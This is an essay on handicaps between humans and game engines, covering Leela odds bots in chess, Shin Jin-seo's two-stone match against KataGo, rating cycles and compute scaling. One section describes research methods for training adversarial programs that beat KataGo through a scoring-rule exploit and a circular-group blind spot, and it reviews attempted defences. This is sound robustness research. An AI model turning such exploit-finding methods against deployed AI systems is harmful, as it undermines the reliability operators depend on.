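The figure of 70 rating points per point of material is far below an older estimate of about 200 for a pawn, which *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* attributes to Kaufman. The paper puts AlphaZero at about 3500 and argues that losing its queen would reduce its effective strength to about 1500, so that a grandmaster rated 2500 should reliably crush it.

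The two rates measure different things. The older one measures how much rating a very strong player loses by giving up material from a full set of pieces, and so how much of an engine's lead over a human each pawn offsets. By Kaufman's 2019 rule, a pawn is worth 200 points when the two players' ratings average about 2830. The Leela team's rate measures how much weaker the next opponent must be when the bot already gives a large handicap and adds one more point of material. It covers players down to club level and below, most of them in fast games, and does not use Leela's own rating.

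Even one set of results can give several rates of rating points per point of material. If a 3500 engine is even with a 2600 player at knight odds and with a 2000 player at two-knight odds, the first knight offsets 900 rating points and the second offsets 600. With a knight counted as three points of material, the rate is 300 for the first knight, 200 for the second, and 250 for the two together.

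The rate of 70 points per unit also seems too low for strong opponents. The Leela Chess Zero announcement that gives this rate puts the gap between queen odds and queen-for-knight odds at more than 400 rating points. The two differ by a knight, which would be worth only 210 points at that rate. Kaufman's classical estimates imply 200 points per unit between ratings of 2000 and 2600. An extra piece probably changes the fair opponent's rating much more among masters than among weaker players, as it does when people give each other odds.

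The prediction about a grandmaster playing against a missing queen was wrong for blitz. By December 2025, Kaufman put the break-even level at queen odds in blitz close to that of an international master, about 900 points above the forecast. The bot did even better in bullet. At 1+0, it won 338 games, drew 50 and lost 58 against players rated over 3000 on Lichess's bullet scale, which runs far above FIDE's.

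For slow games the prediction may be about right. Subtracting the 600-point gap between blitz and classical from a blitz break-even rating of 2400 gives a classical break-even rating of 1800. Extending Kaufman's classical line to a queen, at eight units, gives 1600. If either estimate is right, a 2500 grandmaster should score 98% or more. Kaufman, at 78, generally loses to the queen-odds bot in blitz but generally beats it in rapid games, which is consistent with the prediction.

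### Practice against the same bot

A break-even rating relies on the assumption that an opponent's rating predicts their result. That assumption is less safe when anyone can play the bot thousands of times. By December 2025, the Leela odds bots had played over a million games, about 70% of them at queen odds.

Most strong players gained little from practice at knight odds. Grandmaster David Paravyan needed well over a hundred blitz games for his first win. International master Mario Villanueva played 177 games in January 2025, winning two and losing 169. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* reports that nobody had beaten the bot in nearly a thousand bullet games since a new network was introduced the previous December. People had drawn twenty of those games, and one grandmaster accounted for most of the draws.

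A player can also study the bot's particular weaknesses. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes how one player looked for an opening in which the missing queenside knight would matter most. Leela follows normal opening theory at knight odds, which is risky in sharp positions that open up quickly. The player lost several times before reaching the position he wanted, a line of the Philidor Countergambit in which the nineteenth-century master Paul Morphy sacrificed a rook. He won, but the endgame took dozens of moves even with three extra passed pawns.

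In July 2025 a Lichess user called Catecan, rated 2082, played the rook-odds bot three times as White at 3+2 and drew each game by blocking the position with his pawns and waiting. In the third game, he spent most of the last hundred moves moving his king back and forth between two squares. He scored 50%, compared with Nakamura's 32% at the same handicap and speed, though three games are weak evidence.

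Catecan's much longer record at queen odds is harder to dismiss. The queen-odds leaderboard, which estimates performance after adjusting for colour and time control, put him at 2637 in May 2025, after 4,901 games. That is about 550 points above his Lichess rating, though the two scales may differ slightly. Players with ordinary experience of the bot would need a far higher rating than his to do as well, so the fair handicap for a given rating depends on how often the opponent has played the bot.

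## Shin Jin-seo against KataGo with two stones, July 2026

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, also practised at length before facing an engine in public. In July 2026 he played three games in Seoul against KataGo, an open-source engine by the American programmer David Wu, taking two handicap stones in each. The match marked ten years since Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 without a handicap. Shin lost the first game and won the other two, although some analysts had thought a person might need six stones.

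### The conditions

Shin had two black stones on the board before KataGo's first move, and KataGo received half a point of komi. KataGo estimates that this start puts Black ahead by about 18.5 points. A two-stone handicap counts as one and a half stones in the European system, so a full stone is worth about 12 points here. Nordic Go Dojo's *Table* gives similar values at larger handicaps, with 12.5 points for going from four stones to five and 15.5 for going from five to six. Six stones would be worth roughly 70 to 80 points, about four times what Shin received.

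Shin had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop computing while Shin was thinking, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). It ran on four linked RTX 3090 graphics cards and could examine about 26,000 variations per move, Korea JoongAng Daily reports. The second game lasted four hours and 50 minutes, so Shin must have averaged about two minutes a move after the opening. He earned 50 million won (about $34,000) for each game, another 50 million for each win, and a car for winning two.

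Shin chose the handicap himself. He thought three stones would give him the advantage, according to Son in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. He says in Kyunghyang Shinmun's *알파고 이후 10년…‘인류 최강’ 신진서, AI와 ‘반상의 대결’* that in practice games before the invitation, he had never lost to KataGo with three stones and never won with two. He won more often once he began to prepare seriously.

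Park reports in *인류 최강 신진서, '2점 접바둑'으로 '최강 AI' 이길까* that Shin also forecast his chance of winning, putting it below 10% if the middle game turned into a fight and at 60–70% or more if he could reach the endgame quietly. On those figures, he would need to reach the endgame quietly in about three of every four games to break even.

### The three games

On its second move in the first game, KataGo approached Shin's upper-right corner from three spaces away, which people rarely do. Shin thought the move lost KataGo about a point, but it made a month of his preparation useless. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, told Frank Lantz in an interview that Shin took the strange move as a sign that the engine would try to exploit him, and so played too defensively, then too aggressively to make up for it. Around move 103, Shin tried to split two groups of white stones, and the estimated winning chances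 favoured KataGo for the first time. KataGo then captured five of his stones in the lower right. Shin resigned after 245 moves, 28.8 points behind, with almost two hours left on his clock.

In the second game, Shin took away much of KataGo's room to catch up. When KataGo invaded the lower-right corner, he steered the play into a long joseki, a standard corner sequence that professionals study in advance. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that the players made 53 moves in about five minutes and settled roughly a quarter of the board. Shin could have ended the sequence sooner but chose a more complex version.

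KataGo usually gains on a person through the person's many small errors, each worth a fraction of a point, so it needs enough of the board for them to add up. Suppose Shin would lose 20 points to KataGo over a full board, spread evenly. With a head start worth 18.5 points, he would lose the game by 1.5. If he plays a quarter of the board without error, he loses only 15 points elsewhere and wins by 3.5. In chess, exchanging pieces similarly leaves the stronger player fewer chances to gain from errors.

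Morse thought KataGo allowed the sequence because it has no information about what its opponent has memorized. A player who had to work out those 53 moves during the game would probably make a mistake. But Shin had learned the right moves beforehand, partly from KataGo.

The rest of the game was less quiet than Shin had planned. At move 102, he cut White's large central group in two, a risk he said he would not have taken if he had been short of time. KataGo's counterattack later lowered his estimated winning chance to 89%, and he briefly thought he was losing. Seoul Shinmun's *역시 ‘신공지능’! 최강 바둑 인공지능 꺾었다* (2026) credits his decision to give up three stones in the centre, which ended the complications. He won by 4.5 points after 290 moves.

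Shin spent nearly two and a half minutes on his first move in the third game. He chose not to play an opening that had given him a high winning rate in practice, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다*. He then built territory and avoided large fights. The Korea Times reports that his estimated winning chance never fell below 95%. He won by 11.5 points after 221 moves, so he lost only 7 points of his 18.5-point head start.

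| Game | Result for Shin | Moves | Points lost from the 18.5-point start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | resigned, 28.8 points behind | 245 | 47.3 |
| 19 July | won by 4.5 | 290 | 14.0 |
| 21 July | won by 11.5 | 221 | 7.0 |

The average loss is almost 23 points, which is more than the head start. But most of it comes from the first game, where Shin was already losing and had little reason to keep the margin small. Two stones were enough to offset KataGo's gains in a fairly controlled game, but not in a fight that went badly for Shin. His own forecast had made a similar distinction between quiet games and fights.

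Seven points is also about equal to the value of moving first. Morse pointed out that a player who lost only seven points could hold KataGo roughly level with no handicap stones by taking Black without giving komi. He did not really believe this, because he thought Shin had given up some of the seven points on purpose to simplify the position, which a player can do only when ahead. Shin agreed that he could hardly win an even game by defending and would have to return to his usual fighting style, which had failed in the first game. The seven points are also a net figure, because any points KataGo lost through its own errors reduce the total.

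### Why two stones could be enough

The expectation of six stones came from the engines' history. In 2017 AlphaGo won 3–0 against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, and a later version, AlphaGo Zero, won 100–0 against the program that had played Lee. Engines have improved since. According to The Korea Times, many experts would have considered a single win for Shin a success.

Professionals of earlier generations expected to need far fewer stones, even against perfect play. In *Code Name*, a forum discussion that xela (2026) began, one participant recalled a saying of Go Seigen, one of the greatest players of the twentieth century. Go Seigen supposedly said that against a god he would be unsure of the result with two stones, quite sure of winning with three, and willing to bet his life with four. Another participant remembered professionals claiming that they would always win with three stones,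 or perhaps four. Neither recollection has a source, but both agree with the three or four stones that the European rating formula implies.

The two expectations conflict less than they seem to, because a stone is worth hundreds of Elo points among the strongest players. Labelle estimated about 302 points per stone. The European formula gives about 350 between ratings of 2900 and 3000, and more above that. Both figures are extrapolations.

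At Labelle's rate, one and a half stones make up for about 450 Elo points, so if Shin and KataGo are evenly matched at two stones, Shin should score about 7% without a handicap. Under the European formula, if Shin's European rating would be about 3000, the same handicap makes up for 843 points, and he should score less than 1% without it. An engine can therefore win almost every game without a handicap and still win only about half when it gives two stones.

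The same calculation makes the progress since 2016 look smaller. AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1, which corresponds to a lead of about 240 Elo points, or 0.8 of a stone at Labelle's rate. AlphaGo Zero beat the earlier version 100–0. That score is compatible with any winning chance above about 97%, so AlphaGo Zero was at least 600 points stronger. A 600-point lead is worth two stones at Labelle's rate, but only about 1.2 on the European scale for a program that starts at 3000. Together, the two leads make AlphaGo Zero at least two to three stones stronger than Lee, which corresponds to a nominal handicap of about two and a half to three and a half stones.

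KataGo has probably moved further ahead since then, but it may have little room left to improve. Morse believes that KataGo is within one stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play, because engines beat each other by tiny margins. But two engines that misjudge the same positions could also play very close games, so this evidence isn't conclusive. If Morse is right, and if two stones are fair for Shin against KataGo, then three should be enough for Shin against perfect play, which is close to what Go Seigen supposedly said.

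An engine that tries to induce mistakes, as the Leela bots do in chess, could give its opponent more stones than a perfect player could.

### What Shin and other professionals learned from engines

The engine's opponents have improved as well. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commentated on the match, said that even three stones would have been difficult if people had not spent ten years learning from engines. KataGo is particularly useful for this because it gives evaluations in points. A player can try a different move and see at once that it loses, say, half a point.

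Shin's practice record supports a narrower version of this claim. He had won no games with two stones before he started preparing for the match, and he then began to win some, in too short a time for his general strength to have changed much. The memorized joseki is an example of how such preparation can help. Catecan's results at queen odds in chess showed a similar benefit after thousands of games against Leela.

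The evidence is weaker for the decade as a whole. Other professionals study with the same engines, but an official of the Korea Baduk Association told Park that they cannot hold off KataGo even with three stones and sometimes lose with four. Shin's results may therefore reflect his unusual strength as much as what the profession has learned. Morse thinks Shin dominates Go more than Carlsen dominates chess.

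Morse also thought that Shin calculated sequences of moves at least as well as KataGo in all three games. In his view, KataGo's remaining advantage was in judging the positions at the end of those sequences, such as whether one led to a win by eight points or nine. A player who makes five misjudgements of a fifth of a point each has lost a point without making a move that looks like a mistake. These losses add up slowly, and Shin started with 18.5 points to cover them.

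### KataGo's handicap mode

KataGo can also play a style meant for handicap games, which would have made the match harder. A setting called "playout doubling advantage" controls this style. A playout is one step of KataGo's search, which works much like Leela's. In some of KataGo's training games against itself, one side gets up to eight times as many playouts as the other, or three doublings. The network receives the size of the advantage as an input, so it can learn a different style for each side.

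The side with more playouts learns to seek positions where a shallower search makes mistakes, and the other side learns to avoid them. In the forum discussion *KataGo new run*, Wu guessed that the weaker side would prefer solid moves and would give up a small part of its lead rather than play more sharply to keep it. Shin followed a similar plan in the third game.

In a handicap game, KataGo calculates how large a playout advantage would make the position fair, and plays as if it had that advantage. When KataGo trains against a weaker opponent, that opponent is itself with less search, whereas the Leela odds networks learn from games against imitations of people. KataGo therefore learns to exploit shallow calculation in general, but not the particular mistakes that people make.

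Morse said that the organizers had turned down some of these features for the match, and elsewhere in the interview he treats the handicap mode as off. He had talked with Wu during the games, but the exact settings do not seem to be public. KataGo's three-space approach in the first game fits poorly with his account. At the time, he assumed that the mode was on, and he considered the move extremely unlikely without it.

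Shin's impression fits a reduced setting better. He said afterwards that KataGo's weakness was being "too perfect", because it did not take desperate risks when it was behind. Morse thought the handicap mode would have made the central fight in the second game harder for Shin and might have won it for KataGo.

Nobody seems to have measured how much the handicap mode helps against professionals. The closest comparison is search contempt, which added about 160 Elo points to Leela's results at queen odds. If the handicap mode added as much in Go, it would be worth about half a stone at Shin's level. That would matter in a close match, but it would leave most of the difference between two stones and six unexplained.

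### Other handicap games between professionals and engines

FineArt, an engine from the Chinese company Tencent, has played far more handicap games against professionals, who can challenge it on the Fox Go server and take two stones. Morse puts its winning rate at more than 90% against average professionals and slightly below 90% against the very best. A score of 90% corresponds to a remaining lead of about 380 Elo points, or another stone and a quarter. FineArt's fair handicap in those games would therefore be a little over three stones.

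Those games are casual, and the professionals have about a minute a move. Shin had twice as long after the opening in his second game, as well as prize money to play for and time to prepare. KataGo is also a different engine, so the comparison doesn't show how much any one condition matters. But the comparison suggests that a top professional playing without preparation might need about one stone more than Shin did.

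FineArt's 2017 handicap games on Fox are harder to use as evidence. FineArt played under several accounts and gave two to four stones. In *FineArt playing on Fox with 2-4 Handicaps against 9d players*, a discussion started by event_horizon (2017), another participant gave the records of two accounts as 68 wins to 22 losses and 19 to 12, a combined win rate of 72%. The opponents held the server's top rank, but in the games with two or three stones only a few were professionals, and most of those professionals were inactive or had low ratings.

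Lee Sedol also took a handicap against an engine, in December 2019. He had an extra stone but had to give komi, so his head start was smaller than usual. *Human vs AI handicap go* (Smith, 2019) reports that Lee won the first game and lost the second. One win is weak evidence about the fair handicap, but it shows that a leading professional could already beat an engine with less help than Shin had.

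Two other cases point to larger handicaps. A professional named Nakane played KataGo in 2024, and on the strength of those games xela expected three or four stones to be the starting handicap at the next such event. That event was a test on 14 April 2026 under the name "BlueSpot", with cash incentives for the professionals. The organizers changed the number of stones after each game. Each player had five minutes, followed by three periods of 30 seconds. xela found these results:

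| Handicap stones | Games | Human wins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 (lost on time) |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 |

The professionals won four of seven games, with an average handicap of almost five stones. But there is no clear trend, since they won with four stones and did badly with five. They lost the three-stone game on time, so the result may not reflect the position. xela could not find the players' names, so we can't compare them with Shin.

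With only five minutes, a player cannot check every fight, and a large lead is of little use if one group of stones dies. These games may explain why some analysts expected six stones. Five or six may be reasonable for a professional who is playing fast and has little experience of handicap games. Shin had hours to think and months of practice, and KataGo may not have been using its full handicap style. Each of these should reduce the number of stones he needed.

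### How much a 2–1 score proves

Three games are too few to estimate Shin's chance of winning precisely. With a uniform prior, which treats every winning chance from 0% to 100% as equally likely before the match, Shin's 2–1 win implies a 95% probability that his chance of winning a game with two stones is between about 19% and 93%. This range is equivalent to Shin with two stones being between 250 Elo points below KataGo and 450 above it. At 300 points per stone, the fair handicap could be anywhere from about half a stone to nearly three stones.

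The score is more informative about the larger handicaps. If Shin needed six stones, he would be about 1,200 Elo points short with two and should almost never win. The table applies the same reasoning to other handicaps, assuming 300 points per stone and independent games.

| If the fair handicap is | Shin's chance in each two-stone game | Chance of winning at least two of three |
|---|---|---|
| 2 stones | 50% | 50% |
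| 3 stones | 15% | 6% |
| 4 stones | 3% | 0.3% |
| 6 stones | 0.1% | about 1 in 330,000 |

Six stones is therefore ruled out for Shin under these conditions, four is very unlikely, and three is possible. The independence assumption is doubtful because he learned from the first game and changed his approach, but some dependence between games could not make six stones plausible. His practice record also suggests a figure between two and three, since he had never lost with three stones and had needed preparation to win with two.

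Shin said he still could not confidently claim that he would beat KataGo consistently with two stones, and he did not want to discuss changing the handicap for a rematch. He also thought his victory did not compare with Lee's single win in 2016, which came in an even game.

Morse says the sponsors hope to hold a match every year. Next time they may keep the two stones but let KataGo search during Shin's turns and turn on its handicap mode. If Shin won again, they might turn both features off and reduce his handicap to taking Black without giving komi.

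## Weak programs that beat a superhuman Go program

Shin needed two handicap stones and months of practice to beat KataGo. Programs that lose to novices have beaten it without a handicap, by exploiting a flaw that seems to have played no part in Shin's match. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained two such programs and describe how in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

### Training against a single opponent

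KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues instead trained a new program, the adversary, against a fixed copy of KataGo, using only the adversary's own moves as training data. The adversary could not read the numbers inside KataGo's network, but it could run the network on any position. Its search used the network to predict KataGo's replies, much as the Leela odds bots use a model of human play. Because the adversary began by playing at random, the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo. As it began to win, they moved it to stronger versions and then let KataGo search more before each move.

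One adversary exploited a scoring rule. Under the computer rules that KataGo used, a player gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones, even hopeless ones. The adversary left stones in KataGo's territory, KataGo passed because it seemed far ahead, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while its moves could still affect the result, and this adversary lost every game.

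They repeated the training against the patched program, and the new adversary found a weakness in KataGo's actual play. The table gives the adversary's results against the strongest KataGo network of the time, without the patch. A visit is one step of search, like a node in Leela's search.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
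| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that this network is stronger than any person when it uses more than 128 visits a move. Ten million visits take over an hour a move on good home hardware. The adversary scored 72% over only fifty games, which puts its chance of winning between about 58% and 84%, so it was very probably still the favourite.

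Training this adversary took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6%, won 94% of games at 4,096 visits.

By ordinary standards, the adversary is a poor player. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It played over 2,300 games against the public on the KGS server and settled at a rank of around 17 kyu. By the European rating formula, a 17 kyu player should win about one game in eight million against someone rated 3000, the rating assumed earlier for Shin.

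### The circular groups

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary starts by placing a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside, while KataGo plays elsewhere as if the ring were safe. Once the ring can't escape, the adversary captures it and wins.

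In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse in detail, KataGo's estimate of its winning chance was above 90% before move 10. The adversary then spent more than 100 moves surrounding KataGo's ring of stones. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the stones with a move that someone with a few months' experience might have found. In most games, KataGo's estimate stayed above 99% for much of the game and often fell sharply just one move before the capture.

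David Wu, KataGo's developer, has suggested that the network learned a local method of judging whether a group is alive, and that the method fails on larger groups. Large ring-shaped groups are very rare in normal games, so self-play did little to correct the error.

More search helps only up to a point. The researchers took ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But an adversary trained against deeper search set deeper traps. In five positions from games that KataGo lost at a million visits a move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

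### Why this is not a handicap result

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was then the strongest on KGS. He also beat it after giving it three, five and nine handicap stones. Nine stones are worth more than 100 points, and a professional with that head start would be almost certain to beat any opponent.

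Even top professionals normally lose to programs like KataGo, so Pelrine cannot be more than nine stones stronger in general skill, although these games would imply that if read like the earlier handicap results. A handicap measures a skill gap when the stronger player gains ground throughout the game and the extra stones offset those gains. Here a single misjudgement decided the game, and it set KataGo back by more than nine stones were worth.

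The weaker side needed no extra stones or time, but it needed resources before the game. The adversary had a lot of computing power and a copy of KataGo to practise against, and Pelrine had the adversary's games to study. KataGo did not learn from its losses, whereas a person who lost this way could be taught to avoid the trap in a few minutes.

### Attempts to remove the flaw

From December 2022, KataGo's training run started 0.08% of its games from positions with these rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the newer networks. Using a slightly different version of the same trick, it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits a move.

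Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and tried two other defences. They put one program through nine rounds of training an attacker to beat it and then training it to beat the attacker. They also built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's convolutional one, in case the convolutional design caused the weakness. They then trained a new attacker against each defended program.

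| Defended program | Search per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 visits | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| vision transformer | 65,536 visits | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, the group's summary of its work. The attackers differed in how much training they had, so the rows don't rank the defences. For example, KataGo did not necessarily get worse between December and May. The transformer program was also weaker than KataGo, at roughly the level of top human players.

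All the attackers in the table won by capturing rings, which varied in size, position and contents. People see little difference between these rings and can defend against all of them, but a program trained against one variant often lost to the next. Another attacker exploited an unrelated flaw. KataGo gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. This attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but won less often when KataGo searched more.

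The defences did make attacks take more computation. A fresh attacker trained against the program that had been through nine rounds won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Finding a new attack also took more computation than defending against a known one. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a Go program might become fully resistant if researchers could generate enough different attacks to train it on.

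The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes a March 2024 game in which Pelrine beat the December 2023 network by hand, though the network played without search. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024. KataGo has continued training since then, so these results don't show whether its current networks still have the flaw.

### What a cycle does to ratings

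No set of Elo ratings can fit the results among the adversary, KataGo and an ordinary amateur. The adversary usually beats KataGo, KataGo usually beats the amateur, and the amateur usually beats the adversary. In the Elo formula, the player with the higher expected score must have the higher rating. The adversary would therefore have to be rated above KataGo, KataGo above the amateur, and the amateur above the adversary, which is impossible.

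If the three play each other equally often, each scores 50% overall. The Elo method gives them equal ratings and predicts 50% in every game, which is wrong by 40 percentage points. The problem was less severe in the earlier example from Bertrand and colleagues, because there was a clear best player and a better method could have ranked the players correctly. No method can correctly rank players in a cycle, since A would have to be above B, B above C, and C above A.

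The ratings also depend on who else is playing. Suppose the group has one A, one B and ten players like C, who score 50% against each other. The best-fitting Elo ratings now put B about 515 points above A and predict that B will score 95% against A, although the true figure is still 10%. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) also describes how adding near-copies of one player can quickly increase Elo's errors. Real rating lists are much like this group, because nearly everyone on them plays in the usual way. KataGo's rating therefore predicts its results against those players but not against an opponent that specializes in exploiting KataGo's mistakes.

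The same improvement can also be worth very different amounts against different opponents. Searching 50 times as much adds about 830 Elo points to a KataGo network in games against other KataGo networks, according to Wang and colleagues' figures. If that trend continued, going from 4,096 to 10 million visits would add nearly 1,700 points. Against the adversary, the same increase raised KataGo's score from 2.7% to 28%, a gain of only about 460 points.

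### Whether cycles become rarer near the top

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that cycles are common among middling players and rare among the best and the worst. Plotting general skill as height and the number of cycles at each level as width gives the shape of a spinning top. Many styles of play can work at a middling level, each good against some and bad against others. Few styles work among the strongest players, so results there depend mostly on skill.

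"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains enormous cycles, in which each program beats the next and the last beats the first. The proof uses programs that identify themselves through a code in their opening moves. Once two programs have recognized each other, they look up in a table which of them is supposed to win, and play accordingly. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle. Half a Go board has room for about 1,000 bits of code, enough for a cycle of at least 2^1000 programs. Such programs would be weak and nobody would play like them, so the proof doesn't show where players will meet cycles.

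Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 players for each of several games, mainly by varying how deeply standard programs searched. They looked for the mixture of players that no other player could beat on average, removed those players as the top layer, and repeated the process with the rest. The layers of middling strength contained the most players, while the strongest and weakest layers contained few. But they tested Go only on a 3-by-3 board, and even there the strongest players could not be ranked in a single clear order.

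Human games show a similar pattern. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, analyzed more than a billion online games. They found that cycles were most common at ratings of roughly 1300 to 1700, which was also about where there were the most players, and rarer at higher and lower ratings. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same rise and fall in xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

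Wang and colleagues regard their adversary as evidence against this view, because it forms a cycle that includes a program far stronger than any professional. The disagreement is partly about what counts as top-level play. Cycles must disappear at perfect play, because no opponent can come out ahead of a perfect player over games with both colours. KataGo beats professionals but loses to a 17 kyu program, so judged by its worst results, it is far from perfect. The studies that found few cycles among strong players were also unlikely to find this one, because for chess and Go they used only ordinary players and standard search programs, not programs trained solely to beat one strong opponent.

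The ring attack also strengthens the earlier doubt about Morse's estimate that KataGo is within one stone of perfect play, because top engines share this weakness. Tseng and colleagues list five other strong Go programs that lose to the attack, including FineArt and Leela Zero.

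## What more computation buys as play approaches perfection

In the matches described so far, the two sides differed in experience, style and weaknesses as well as in strength. An experimenter can remove most of the other differences by playing a program against a copy of itself that has more computation. Experimenters usually increase computation by doubling it, so even a constant gain per doubling means diminishing returns. If every doubling adds 100 rating points, a program that spends one second a move needs one more second to gain 100 points, while a program that spends an hour a move needs another hour to gain the same amount.

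### Hex, where the gain is steady until it stops

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board. The first to connect their two sides wins, and there are no draws. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, varying the size of the networks and the length of their training. He saved 2,800 versions during training and played each pair against each other 1,024 times. The best networks won about half their games against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes.

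Jones took the highest rating that any network reached with each amount of training computation. On every board size, the networks play no better than at random up to a certain amount of computation. Beyond it, the rating rises by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in computation until play is perfect. Adding a row to the board multiplies the computation needed for perfect play by seven.

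Jones summarizes the slope as a rule that a player with twice the opponent's computation wins about two-thirds of the games. That score is two points won for each point lost, which corresponds to 400 × log₁₀(2), or 120 Elo points. The rule is a convenient approximation that slightly understates the measured slope of 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in computation, at which a doubling is worth about 150 points and a score of 70%. When Jones instead rated every network by its games against a single top network, the slope was 600 points, so a doubling was worth 180 points and a score of 74%.

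The rule matches a simple model. Each player draws as many random numbers as they have units of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws holds two of every three numbers, so they have a two-thirds chance of holding the highest. In this model the gain per doubling never shrinks, because there is always a higher number to draw. If the players instead drew from the whole numbers up to 1,000, both would eventually draw 1,000, and further draws would be useless. Jones thinks the match with Hex may be a coincidence.

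A player can also use computation to search during the game. On the 9-by-9 board, Jones varied the search from 1 to 512 nodes a move and found that ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much search. If ten times as much training is worth 500 points, so is 15 times as much search, and each doubling of search is worth about 128 points.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites work in which Neumann and Gros found the straight-line relation seen in Hex in Connect Four and Pentago too.

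### Chess engines gain less at longer time controls

Over the history of computer chess, the gain from doubling computing power looks fairly modest. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) compares programs from 1957 to 2019 and associates ten times the computing power with 242 more rating points, or 73 per doubling. IBM's Deep Blue team, which planned its hardware to beat Kasparov, had assumed 200 points for the same tenfold increase, or 60 per doubling. But the programs also improved over those six decades, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of computation.

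Andreas Strangmüller did isolate it in 2016. He played the engine Komodo 9.3 against itself in eight matches of 3,000 games each, giving one copy twice as much time as the other. Each copy gained a hundredth of its starting time for every move. The table shows five of the results, from the Chessprogramming wiki's *Match Statistics*.

| Starting time for the game | Slower copy's wins | Draws | Slower copy's losses | Gain in Elo points |
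|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds against 10 | 45.0% | 49.2% | 5.8% | 144 |
| 80 seconds against 40 | 36.7% | 57.9% | 5.4% | 112 |
| 320 seconds against 160 | 30.5% | 65.3% | 4.2% | 93 |
| 1,280 seconds against 640 | 21.8% | 73.2% | 5.1% | 59 |
| 2,560 seconds against 1,280 | 19.0% | 76.6% | 4.4% | 51 |

The eighth doubling was worth about a third as much as the first, and the share of draws had risen by half.

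How much a program gains from extra time depends on its strength as well as on the time it already has. In 2021 the programmer Ed Schröder tested eleven engines of different strengths, and rebel13.nl's *time odds matches* gives the gains. Fruit 2.1, rated about 2700, gained 121 points when its time went from one second a move to two, and 112 when it went from eight to 16. Stockfish 14, rated about 3700, gained 38 and 24 points from the same increases. In those matches, 39% to 44% of Fruit's games were draws, compared with 84% to 89% of Stockfish's.

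The most recent large tests come from the Stockfish project. *Useful data*, a page on the project's wiki, reports matches between Stockfish 17, released in 2024, and Stockfish 14. The two versions first played with equal time, and then Stockfish 14 was given up to eight times as much. The change in the result shows how much the extra time helped Stockfish 14.

| Stockfish 17's time | Openings | Stockfish 14 with equal time | Stockfish 14 with eight times as long | Gain per doubling |
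|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | balanced | −108 | +15 | 41 |
| 10 seconds | unbalanced | −165 | +18 | 61 |
| 60 seconds | balanced | −72 | −7 | 21 |
| 60 seconds | unbalanced | −164 | −46 | 39 |

A February 2025 test of a different engine, Torch 3, gave a similar figure. Pohl (2025) gave the engine 30% more time than its usual three minutes plus one second a move, and it gained about 20 points on unbalanced openings. At that rate, doubling the time would add about 53 points.

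The Stockfish matches also show how much extra time it takes to offset a skill gap. On unbalanced openings, Stockfish 17 was about 165 points ahead of Stockfish 14 in both the ten-second and the one-minute games. To match it, Stockfish 14 needed about six times as long in the ten-second games but about 16 times as long in the one-minute games, because each doubling of its time added fewer points in the slower games. The wiki's estimate for the one-minute games goes beyond the longest time the developers tested.

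Larger handicaps are possible between engines of different generations. In *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre*, Kovaci gave Houdini 6, an engine from 2017, a hundred times as much time as its modern opponents, and it scored 50.6% in 400 games.

### How much of the decline comes from draws

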